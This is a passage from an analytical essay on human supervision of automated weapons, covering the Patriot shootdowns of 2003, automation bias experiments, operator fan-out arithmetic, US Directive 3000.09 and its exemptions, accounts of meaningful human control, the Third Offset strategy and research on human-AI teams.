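Hawley also argues that supervising a machine is harder than it looks, even for people who know its faults. Nobody can watch closely for hours while nothing happens. A supervisor who has been watching loosely lacks what psychologists call situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. When something goes wrong, that person has to regain this awareness before making a decision, which adds a step to the time-budget test. If a crew have 60 seconds and need 40 to work out what they are looking at, they have 20 left to decide, whereas someone who had been controlling the engagement all along might have had nearly the full minute.

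People who rarely do a task by hand also get worse at it. The cases that need human intervention tend to be unusual, and they take more expertise than the routine work the machine has taken over. Hawley therefore thinks automation often increases the need for training, while armies tend to assume the opposite. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated.

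*Machine Failing* is more sceptical that better crews would have made a substantial difference, because even experts would have had very little time and information to overrule Patriot. It puts more of the blame on a development process in which operators tried the system only near the end, when changing the design was slow and expensive. Hawley makes a similar criticism, so they disagree mostly about how much expertise could have made up for that process. The evidence is mixed. A crew trained on false alarms might have waited a few more seconds for the Tornado to change course, but they would have risked their own safety by waiting. In the F/A-18 case, either an officer who knew the controls better or controls that were harder to misunderstand would probably have prevented the shootdown.

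The Army later changed the controls. Hawley's 2011 Armed Forces Journal article, *Not by widgets alone*, describes a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. This removes the confusion over what "ready" means, but it doesn't show operators whether a track is real. The Army also began teaching crews how to question Patriot's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of upgraded software, especially when events departed from the script.

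### Levels of automation

Psychologists had published a way of describing this division of labour before the invasion. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens argued that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

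They adapted a ten-level scale from earlier work to describe automation in choosing and carrying out an action. At level 1, the person does everything. At level 4, the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out. At level 10, the computer acts without any input from the person. Being in the loop corresponds roughly to level 5 or below, and being on the loop to level 6.

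Applied to Patriot, the four stages show how little the choice of mode affected:

| Stage | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Radar and IFF queries | The same |
| Analysing it | Computer classifies the track | The same |
| Choosing an action | Crew must authorise the launch | Patriot fires unless the crew stop it |
| Carrying it out | Interceptor flies to the target | The same |

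The mistakes of 2003 began in the second row, where Patriot misidentified a Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and radar interference as a ballistic missile. Moving from level 6 to level 5 changes only the third row. It gives the crew a chance to catch an error in the analysis, but only if they have some information that doesn't come from the same analysis.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead people to act on bad advice, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that the machine is reliable.

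Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both in an experiment with 1,000 adults from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify aircraft in a national-security scenario. They gave an initial answer, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied how much testing and training they said the adviser had received.

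The relationship between people's knowledge and experience of AI and their reliance on its advice was a curve, as expected. Those with the least knowledge and experience were slightly inclined to reject the advice, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also varied with the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be. If the curve holds for soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could make them worse supervisors than no course at all. However, the experiment compared people who already differed in their knowledge and didn't test the effect of teaching them.

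Horowitz and Kahn defended using the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect them to behave differently from the public. Their later work casts some doubt on this. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier international sample. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and better at matching their trust to the quality of the advice.

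Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' military training and AI education may explain the result, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets volunteered, and only 236 of the 529 invited completed the survey. They also took it about two years after the public did, when AI had become much more familiar. The Patriot crews of 2003 also had military training, and it had taught them to trust the machine, so what soldiers are taught about a machine seems to matter more than whether they are trained.

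Neither experiment closely resembles work at a control station. The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. Patriot crews had to stay alert through long shifts and then make one decision in a minute, believing that a missile might be coming at them. Horowitz and Kahn concentrated on knowledge and attitudes because they thought earlier research had firmly established the effects of time pressure and task difficulty.

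An earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, bears directly on Patriot. It reported that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. This makes sense, since people who seldom catch a mistake have little reason to keep looking for one. It also means that improving the software reduces the team's errors by less than it reduces the machine's. If a machine's error rate falls tenfold, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, but its supervisors go from catching half of the errors to catching none, the rate of uncaught errors falls only fivefold, from 5 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The team is still safer than before, but its safety now depends entirely on the machine.

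Crews can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues cite USS Vincennes as an example of this algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its output. But Aegis couldn't tell an airliner from a fighter, and the crew overlooked its correct readings more than they rejected them.

### How many machines can one person direct?

Patriot's crews supervised one system. By the 2000s, the Pentagon also wanted single operators to direct several uncrewed aircraft at once, and Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, saw a critical need for research on how people would manage a mixed group of them. Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can direct effectively the fan-out, and estimate it like this:

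> fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without the operator's attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to give it new instructions or fix its problems. While one machine works alone, the operator can attend to the others in turn.

In a hypothetical example, each surveillance drone can fly for 270 seconds before needing 30 seconds of an operator's attention. During those 270 seconds, the operator can attend to nine other drones and return to the first just as it needs help. The fan-out is 270 ÷ 30 + 1 = 10.

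If the drones carry weapons and each one finds a possible target every time it needs attention, the operator spends 60 seconds deciding whether to approve each attack, on top of the usual 30. The interaction time rises to 90 seconds, so the fan-out falls to 270 ÷ 90 + 1 = 4.

Even four is optimistic, because it assumes that the drones need attention in perfect rotation. Real targets appear at irregular times, so two drones will sometimes need the operator at once and one will have to wait. The table uses a standard queueing model in which the neglect and interaction times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with averages of 270 and 90 seconds.

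| Drones | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for attention | Average time from request to completed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0 seconds | 90 seconds |
| 2 | 47% | 23 seconds | 113 seconds |
| 3 | 65% | 53 seconds | 143 seconds |
| 4 | 79% | 93 seconds | 183 seconds |

With four drones, the average request waits longer than it takes to handle, even though the operator is idle a fifth of the time. If the force needs an average response within two minutes, one person can direct only two drones, down from ten, even though the drones fly as well as before.

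A force that wants the other eight back has an obvious place to look. Going back to the simple formula, and ignoring queues:

| Time to approve each attack | Interaction time | Fan-out, rounded down |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 90 seconds | 4 |
| 20 seconds | 50 seconds | 6 |
| 5 seconds | 35 seconds | 8 |
| No approval | 30 seconds | 10 |

Cutting the approval from a minute to five seconds doubles the number of drones per operator. Because interaction time is in the denominator, the fan-out has no upper limit as that time approaches zero, and an operator who needed one second per drone could nominally direct 271. Force multiplication is therefore greatest when the operator spends the least time on each drone. This follows from the arithmetic, whether or not anyone wants to remove people from the decision.

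A better way to raise the fan-out is to build machines that need attention less often. If the drones could fly for 810 seconds between requests, one operator could direct ten of them and still spend a full minute on every attack (810 ÷ 90 + 1 = 10). But neglect time depends on what the enemy does as well as on the drone's design. On a quiet patrol, a good drone may go hours without finding anything that needs a decision. In a heavy attack, it might find a target every 30 seconds, and the same operator could then keep up with only one drone (30 ÷ 90 + 1 ≈ 1.3).

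Hawley thinks that large numbers of incoming ballistic missiles clearly require Patriot to operate near-autonomously, and that crews who insisted on supervising each engagement closely could be overwhelmed. But the Defense Science Board expected Patriot to do missile defence and air defence at the same time in future wars, and it wanted operators to have more oversight in those wars. Operators would have the least time for oversight during a heavy missile attack, when friendly aircraft might also be among the missiles.

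## 2012 to 2023: Rules on human judgment, and their exception for fast and massed attacks

### Directive 3000.09

US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, makes its main exception for fast or massed attacks. The Department of Defense issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, no country had published such a detailed policy before.

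Both versions require designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither explains what level is appropriate or who decides. The requirement applies to what the design allows, so it doesn't oblige anyone to approve each attack. A commander who studies the weapon, the area and the likely targets, and then activates a system that picks its own targets, may have exercised enough judgment. The vagueness lets one rule cover everything from homing torpedoes to missile shields, but it also makes it hard for an outsider to show that the Pentagon has broken the rule.

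The testing duties are more definite. Developers must test each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time its commander intended, or else stop or ask for more input. The 2023 version adds limits on area. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the Pentagon therefore cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. The new text also gives an example of a clear display, one that shows operators which actions they have to take and which the system will take. The officer who ordered Patriot's launchers to "ready" in 2003 lacked this information.

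In 2012 these measures had to "ensure" that a weapon worked as expected, while in 2023 they have to provide "sufficient confidence" that it will. Scharre calls this a softer requirement, but it is also more realistic. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties in 2003, so showing that a new system does better would take about 60,000 trials without an error.

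Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons, once before formal development and again before fielding.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman |
| Modified weapons | No specific rule on repeating the review | New review if the algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially |
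| Waiver in urgent need | All three approvers request it, and it cannot cover the legal review | Any one of four officials can request it, and the clause has no exception for the legal review |

In both versions, the deputy secretary of defense decides whether to grant the waiver. The 2023 text still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews.

It is unclear how much the senior review has constrained anyone. Human Rights Watch quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Perhaps the prospect of a review deterred developers, or perhaps everything they built was exempt. The experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought the revision made a vague process usable without imposing major new limits.

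The directive doesn't cover some fast systems, including cyber weapons, which can attack software faster than any missile can fly. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, said that other policies governed cyber weapons (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The 2023 version also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so a program that only ranks targets for an officer is probably exempt, however quickly the officer approves them.

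### The exemption

The 2012 directive lets supervised autonomous weapons skip the senior review if they are for "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". "Time-critical" reflects the argument from response time, and "saturation" the argument from numbers. The exemption covers only the senior review, so these weapons still need testing, legal review and a design that allows for human judgment.

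Even Human Rights Watch accepts that the exception "may be legitimate", because it covers only weapons that defend a particular site or vehicle, aim at objects, and have an operator who can stop them.

Limits on place and time reduce what can go wrong between the captain's decision and the weapon's shot. Suppose something harmless that matches a gun's firing criteria enters its range at random, on average once every 100 hours. The chance that this happens at least once while the gun is in automatic mode is:

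> 1 − e^(−hours ÷ 100)

That is 1% for one hour, 21% for a day and 99.9% for 30 days. If the gun covers twice the area and harmless objects are evenly spread, the figure for a day rises to 38%. A captain who switches the gun to automatic for an hour after a missile warning therefore takes a much smaller risk than one who leaves it on for a month. The exemption allows both because it sets no maximum duration, and it doesn't define "local" either.

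Supervision is a limited safeguard because a weapon only needs to fire by itself when its operator doesn't have time to check each target. The operator then can't prevent the first mistake, but can switch the weapon off to prevent later ones. A faulty system that fires at a wrong target every 15 seconds will make about three mistakes if its supervisor takes 45 seconds to notice and stop it, and 40 if nobody intervenes for ten minutes. The directive requires that operators be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which implies that some damage may occur first. Intervention can limit the damage from a recurring fault, but it would come too late if the first mistake were to shoot down an airliner.

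The restriction to objects wouldn't protect an airliner either. The 2012 text rules out "selecting humans as targets", and the 2023 text allows only "materiel targets", which Scharre takes to include aircraft and vehicles. Iran Air Flight 655 would count as an object even though it had about 290 people on board. The argument for automatic fire is much stronger when the target is a missile, which has nobody on board.

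In 2023 the Department of Defense loosened the exemption to let a networked weapon defend a crewed site or vehicle from another location. Scharre points out that the old rule kept people beside the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. A distant operator depends on a data link, which the enemy may jam.

The new version also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and for these it drops the condition that the attack be time-critical or a saturation attack. This is hard to justify on the original grounds, because an uncrewed boat has no crew to save, and if the attack is slow, someone has time to decide. Force multiplication is a better argument, because a navy could protect many boats without assigning an operator to approve each shot. That may be worth having, but the exemption was originally meant for emergencies, not for saving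 staff. A 2026 order to revise the directive has reopened these questions.

### Three accounts of meaningful human control

The directive's critics generally prefer the standard of meaningful human control. Two invented cases help show what that standard would require. In one, the captain of a warship in open sea receives a missile warning and sets a close-in gun to automatic for an hour. In the other, an officer approves a computer's list of ground targets, spending ten seconds on each.

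Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) proposed the standard in response to British policy. A minister had promised that weapons would always be under human control. But a Ministry of Defence doctrine note of 2011 described letting an uncrewed aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and thought it could be entirely legal. Article 36, a British campaign group, argued that a promise of "human control" meant little unless the government explained what it involved. It set three minimum requirements for each individual attack:

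- **Information:** the operator and planners know the target area, why someone or something has suggested the target, the aim of the mission and the weapon's likely effects.
- **Action:** a person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability:** the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the results.

Whether the gun passes depends on what counts as an individual attack. If the hour's defence is one attack, the captain started it by switching to automatic, but if each burst is a separate attack, nobody took the required step. Article 36 accepts that one attack can include several targets. It also notes the argument that ships' anti-missile systems are lawful because operators understand the sensors and control where and for how long the systems run. But it doesn't think setting a mission's parameters is enough in itself. In June 2013 a British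 minister gave Parliament roughly that assurance, saying that a person is always involved in setting the parameters of automatic defences, according to Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013).

The officer with the list clearly takes a positive step and can be held accountable, but ten seconds is probably too short to absorb the information Article 36 requires. So the officer may have less meaningful control than the captain, even though only the officer is in the loop.

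Roff and Moyes (2016) developed the idea in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for diplomats. They argued that pressing a fire button in response to a computer prompt, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", isn't control in any substantive sense. They identified four elements of control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the surroundings; timely action with the potential for timely intervention; and accountability. Control also has to operate before, during and after the use of force, so good training or a later inquiry can't make up for a lack of control during an attack.

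The captain's gun does fairly well on predictability, because it applies narrow criteria over a short range for a limited time. It does less well on timely intervention, though Roff and Moyes are surprisingly flexible about what that requires. They write that "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that another system or process could intervene in place of a person. An automatic cut-off that stops the gun from firing towards a friendly ship might therefore count. It would be a useful safety device, but it seems odd to call it human control.

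Their rule against moving from one attack to the next without a human order is stricter. It would stop a drone from crossing a region and destroying whatever fits a description. But they acknowledge that the law doesn't specify how far apart in space or time two strikes must be to count as separate attacks. For the officer, their framework identifies the right problem but doesn't set how many seconds are enough. They regard the threshold as a political choice.

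In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. They drew on philosophical work about when people are responsible for their actions.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. One can check this by asking what the system would have done if the facts had been different. For example, an image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies, but it had learned to look for snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it failed when someone showed it a husky in the snow.

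A close-in gun has a similar weakness, because criteria that pick out missiles over open sea might also fit friendly aircraft near an airfield or a fleet. Whether the gun meets the tracking condition can therefore depend on where it is used.

A force could measure tracking for the officer by having trainers plant mistakes in the target list and compare how often officers approve them with how often they approve sound targets. If officers approve 97% of the sound targets and 92% of the planted mistakes, their decisions hardly depend on whether a target is sound. If they approve 97% of the sound targets but only 10% of the mistakes, ten seconds may be enough time to decide.

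Tracing requires at least one person who can understand both what the system may do and that others may hold them responsible for it. That person needn't be present during the attack. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely by the time of the crash, but is responsible for it because they chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how tracing can fail when knowledge and responsibility are split between people. The programmers know the machine's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. Something close to this happened with Patriot in 2003, when testers knew about misclassifications that the crews' training left out.

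Under this account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this because they treat control as necessary but not sufficient for acceptable use. Having control also makes the commander clearly to blame, which is part of what they want from the concept.

### Is there still room for control?

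An essay in The Cipher Brief, written while Robert Work was US deputy secretary of defense (2014–2017), predicted that future weapons would be too fast and too numerous for human commanders to keep up with. It also predicted that enemies would cut communications, forcing the weapons to operate on their own. According to the essay, the machines would apply the same targeting rules as American soldiers.

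This is plausible for missile defence, because a ship's crew can't choose when a missile arrives. It is much less plausible for attacks on the ground, because a force planning an attack can often wait for more information. A weapon that loses its communications link also doesn't have to choose new targets. The 2012 directive prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft from doing so, although the 2023 version doesn't repeat the rule. The military drawback of such a rule is that jamming becomes an easy way to neutralise a drone.

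Having a machine apply the rules is also a problem because attackers must weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Article 36 argues that no formula determines how much harm is too much, so a person has to make a moral judgement. This judgement is often needed before bombing a house, but rarely before destroying a missile over open sea.

Another answer to the shortage of time is to exercise control beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the legal scholar Roorda's argument that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures when deciding where and how to use an autonomous weapon. Others, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, insist that a person must decide close to the time of each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle, because they think control doesn't require closeness in time or space. But they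 doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a commander would have to judge the weapon's software, its resistance to tampering, the likely presence of civilians and whether anyone could switch the weapon off in time.

The disagreement is largely about how much can change after the commander decides. Little is likely to change during an hour in open sea, so advance control suits the captain's gun. It is poorly suited to a weapon that searches widely for targets among civilians, because a great deal can change during a week over a city.

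Armed forces have relied on advance control longest in air defence, and Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, think the results are discouraging. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems and examined well-known failures. They argue, in Bode's (2021) summary, that decades of developing, testing and using such systems have gradually reduced meaningful human control in specific situations. They worry that this sets a precedent, and that governments that accept these systems as properly controlled may accept similarly weak control elsewhere. They cite an estimate that 89 states have air-defence systems, so such a precedent could spread widely.

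Their catalogue is qualitative, so it can't show how much control has been lost, and we can learn little about how often the systems work by studying prominent failures. Earlier arrangements failed too. The crew of USS Stark had full manual control and didn't fire. But the concern about precedent still holds, because it doesn't depend on automatic air defence being a mistake. If a gun is acceptable because it shoots at missiles over water, we can infer very little from that about a drone that looks for vehicles in a town.

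### Four official wordings

| Body | Wording or approach |
|---|---|
| United States, 2012 and 2023 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| United Kingdom, 2022 | Opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" |
| NATO, 2021 | Appropriate judgement and care in developing and using AI, with clear human responsibility |
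| International Committee of the Red Cross, 2021 | Limits on targets, duration, area, scale and situation, with supervision and the ability to deactivate the weapon in time |

The United States chose the word "judgment" deliberately. Human Rights Watch found that the 2023 directive had deleted several references to "control", and a Pentagon official explained that the word had raised questions about how it differed from judgment. The two do differ, since a commander can exercise good judgment when launching a weapon but be unable to stop it afterwards, and a person who can stop a weapon may not know when to do so.

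The British word, "involvement", is weaker than "judgment" or "control", since a person can be involved without judging or controlling anything. The campaigners quoted in UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* welcomed the recognition that some weapons would be unacceptable but complained about the lack of detail. NATO's principles cover military AI in general, so they apply to decision-support software that the US directive probably leaves out, but they don't specify how much judgment a strike requires.

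The Red Cross's proposal is the most specific. Its limits on time and place resemble the conditions that make the American exemption tolerable, but it would apply them to autonomous weapons generally and prohibit those that target people. It also suggests using autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The captain's gun could probably meet that condition in open sea, but a long-range air-defence battery in automatic mode beneath an airline route could not.

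## 2014 to 2020: Teaming becomes US strategy, and its premises are challenged

### The Third Offset

In November 2014 the US defense secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced a search for technologies that would preserve American military superiority. His deputy, Robert Work, developed this effort into the Third Offset strategy, which put human–machine teaming at the center of US defense planning. An offset strategy makes up for an opponent's strength without matching it in numbers. Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, described two earlier ones. In the 1950s the United States relied on battlefield nuclear weapons to offset the Soviet Union's larger forces. After the Soviet Union reached nuclear parity, the United States turned to precision-guided conventional weapons.

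Work thought this second advantage was running out. Russia and China were spending heavily to match American guided weapons, while the Pentagon had concentrated for 14 years on wars in the Middle East. The hardest problem was getting forces across an ocean, under cyberattack and jamming, into a region where the enemy could fire missiles as far and as accurately as the United States could. A year later, Work said the strategy focused entirely on deterring those two countries (Pellerin, 2016, *Offset strategy depends on deterring great powers, Work says*).

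According to a retrospective in *Small Wars Journal* (2025), the strategy was also Work's effort to give an unfocused department a priority. Its early funding was modest. *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy* (Sadler, 2016) reports that the Pentagon asked for $3.6 billion in 2017, about 0.6% of its budget, and planned to spend $3 billion on human–machine teaming over five years.

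Work named five building blocks:

| Building block | One of Work's examples |
|---|---|
| Learning machines | Software that responds to a cyberattack |
| Human–machine collaboration | The F-35 pilot's helmet, which displays data the aircraft has already combined |
| Assisted human operations | Wearable electronics for infantry |
| Human–machine combat teaming | An Apache helicopter working with a Gray Eagle drone |
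| Networked semi-autonomous weapons | A small bomb that can find its way without GPS |

The second item, collaboration, and the fourth, combat teaming, are easy to confuse. In collaboration, a machine helps a person decide, which mostly serves the argument from response time. In combat teaming, people and uncrewed vehicles carry out an operation together. This mostly serves force multiplication, since Work wanted one mission commander to direct a whole swarm in place of several operators for each craft. When he summed up the list immediately after going through it, he called the fifth item "autonomous weapons" instead of semi-autonomous ones. The slip matters because a semi-autonomous weapon leaves the choice of targets to an operator.

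Work insisted that people would stay in charge. In Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), he compared the result to Iron Man, a person whom a machine makes more powerful. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported him saying that the aim was to enhance and accelerate human control, not to replace it. But accelerating control can conflict with keeping it, as Sadler, a US Navy captain who supported the strategy, acknowledged more openly. He listed speed as the strategy's first advantage and wrote that engaging targets ever faster "diminishes direct human control".

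The strategy rested on three premises, some of which have held up better than others: that some tasks need machine speed, that a person working with a machine does better than either alone, and that the slower side loses.

### Which tasks need machine speed?

Robert Work believed that only people should decide when to use lethal force, but he made an exception for defence against attacks "at machine speeds". His examples differ in what the machine decides and how serious a mistake would be.

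One was Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets. As Work described it, the computer predicts where each rocket will land and doesn't fire at those heading for open ground. The case for automation is strong because nobody is on board a rocket, so an unnecessary shot just wastes an interceptor. People may die if the system wrongly holds fire, but a slow human decision would carry the same risk.

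Speed also justifies automating the first response to a cyber attack, but it gives little reason to automate retaliation. Malicious software can spread within a fraction of a second, and a program can disconnect an infected computer before an operator has read the alert. Disconnecting a computer is usually reversible. Attacking the apparent sender is much harder to undo, and a government can wait for better evidence before doing it.

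In electronic warfare, the delay Work wanted to remove was mostly the time it took to engineer countermeasures. When an aircraft met an unfamiliar radar signal, the crew had to bring a recording home, and specialists later worked out how to counter it. Two research programmes aimed to have machines do this work during the flight. The machines would not choose people to kill, though a mistake would probably leave the radar unjammed, and the crew could die as a result.

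Work also gave the example of missiles "screaming in at you at Mach 6", in Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army*. That speed alone may still leave time for a human decision. At high altitude, Mach 6 is about 1,800 metres a second. Suppose a radar detects such a missile 300 kilometres away and the crew must destroy it at least 20 kilometres out. The missile covers the distance between in 156 seconds. If confirming the contact and getting an interceptor to it take 35 seconds, the crew have about two minutes to decide. They would have less time against a much slower sea-skimming missile, which stays below the horizon until it is close. But if 20 missiles arrive together and one officer considers them in turn, the officer has six seconds for each, so the size of the salvo rules out individual decisions in this example.

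For attacks, Work kept a person involved. He imagined seven missiles flying at a group of ships, with one missile observing the defences and sending back anything new. Software would suggest a change, and the mission commander would decide whether to make it before launching the next seven. The commander can do this because the attacker chooses when to launch.

Massie (2016), a British officer working at US Air Force headquarters, offered a more general test in *Autonomy and the Future Force*. He argued that the right amount of supervision depends on how predictable the surroundings are. An airliner's autopilot can run with little supervision because its task is repetitive. A machine close to an enemy who is trying to surprise it faces situations nobody anticipated, so people have less reason to trust it. Massie thought a Patriot battery could fire by itself in a high-intensity war if it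 was covering a cleared free-fire area. By the same test, the crowded skies of 2003 called for closer supervision, as the Defense Science Board had already concluded.

Massie's test creates a problem for the strategy, because the demand for speed is often greatest close to the enemy, where predictions are least reliable. The usual solution is to decide in advance. Breaking Defense quotes Work describing a pilot who could turn six knobs to assign missions to four uncrewed wingmen. One possible instruction was to scan a sector and launch at anything that didn't return an IFF signal. That instruction could also hit friendly aircraft, such as the British Tornado that Patriot shot down in 2003, which wasn't returning a signal.

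### Centaur chess

Work drew on chess to support the second premise. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Work thought a 2005 tournament mattered more, because two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters and powerful chess machines. Chess players call a team of a person and a chess program a centaur.

Work's account was accurate, but Kasparov had drawn a narrower lesson from the tournament. In a 2010 essay quoted in The Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010), he wrote that the amateurs won because they were skilled at directing their computers to look deeply into particular positions. A better process allowed weak players to beat strong ones. The result showed that a well-organised team could beat the machines of 2005, but not that adding a person would generally help.

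The chess example also provided no evidence about speed. Players in the early human–computer matches typically had an hour each per game, ample time to test candidate moves and compare programs. Robert Work cited chess to support helping people make "better decisions faster", but the players in his example improved their decisions by spending time on them.

Centaurs were already losing their advantage over chess programs when Work gave his speeches. In 2013, Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages* reported on research by Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess. He found that centaurs had played many of the best games in history, but that programs alone were surpassing them. In a 2017 tournament open to both, a program came first and the best centaur came third.

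In centaur chess, one of the person's main jobs was to choose between programs that disagreed. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) points out that engines became so strong that it no longer made sense for a person to do this. When researchers later found that combining different programs could still improve play, they used another program to choose between them.

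Correspondence chess gives people their best remaining chance to add something to an engine's play, because they have days for each move and may use any engine. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards reports that he won a strong event in 1996 with nine more wins than losses. When he became world champion in the 2020s, he had only two more, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Strong events now often end without a single win. People have very little left to add, though these results don't prove that they add nothing, since chess may simply be a draw when both sides play well enough.

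Chess has fixed rules, a fully visible board and an agreed definition of winning, and an engine can practise against itself millions of times. War has none of these features, so people may remain useful in it for much longer than in chess. That has to be shown for each task, however, and can't be inferred from chess tournaments.

### What experiments on human–AI teams found

Better evidence came from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 comparisons.

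To put different tasks on one scale, the researchers used a measure called Hedges' *g*. Leaving out a small correction for sample size, it is:

> *g* = (team's average score − comparison's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

A *g* of zero means no difference. The teams' *g* was 0.64 compared with people working alone, a medium to large improvement, but −0.23 compared with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. If scores follow a bell curve, −0.23 puts the average team at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's results. On average, AI helped people, but the better partner alone scored higher than the team.

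The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. Where people were better than the AI, the team beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). The type of task also mattered. Teams did worse than the stronger partner alone when choosing between fixed options (−0.27), and may have done better when creating text or images (0.19, not statistically distinguishable from zero).

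One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss shows the pattern with the same design and two different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A simple sum helps to explain it:

> team's correct answers = AI's correct answers + AI errors the person fixes − correct AI answers the person spoils

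Out of 1,000 hotel reviews, the AI gets 730 right. If people fix 60 of its errors but change 100 correct answers to wrong ones, the team gets 690. People who are poor at a task are probably also poor at knowing when to overrule the AI. If people and the AI made their errors independently, at least one of them would have been right on about 88% of the reviews, but the team got only 69% right.

The analysis raises a problem for relying on a person to approve a computer's targets. In more than 95% of the systems it covered, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and most of the tasks were choices between fixed options. As targeting software improves, it gets closer to the point where having a person approve its targets makes the average result worse.

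But average accuracy is the wrong measure when some errors matter far more than others. Suppose a machine assesses 1,000 possible targets and gets 50 wrong, including five family homes it labels as military. A reviewer who catches all five homes but wrongly rejects 60 valid targets lowers the accuracy from 95% to 89.5%. Most people would still want that reviewer. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same general point about rare, very harmful errors in medicine and law.

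It was also possible that newer AI would make a better partner. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI systems, notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. But the loss returned in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update on generative AI that drew on 420 papers, almost none of them in the first analysis.

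| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Team against the better partner alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The second figure for 2026 is weaker because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone. AI agents also did the update's searching and reading, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The update found that teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it fits SAGE, whose computer tracked the aircraft while officers chose the weapons, better than it fits a person approving a machine's finished answer.

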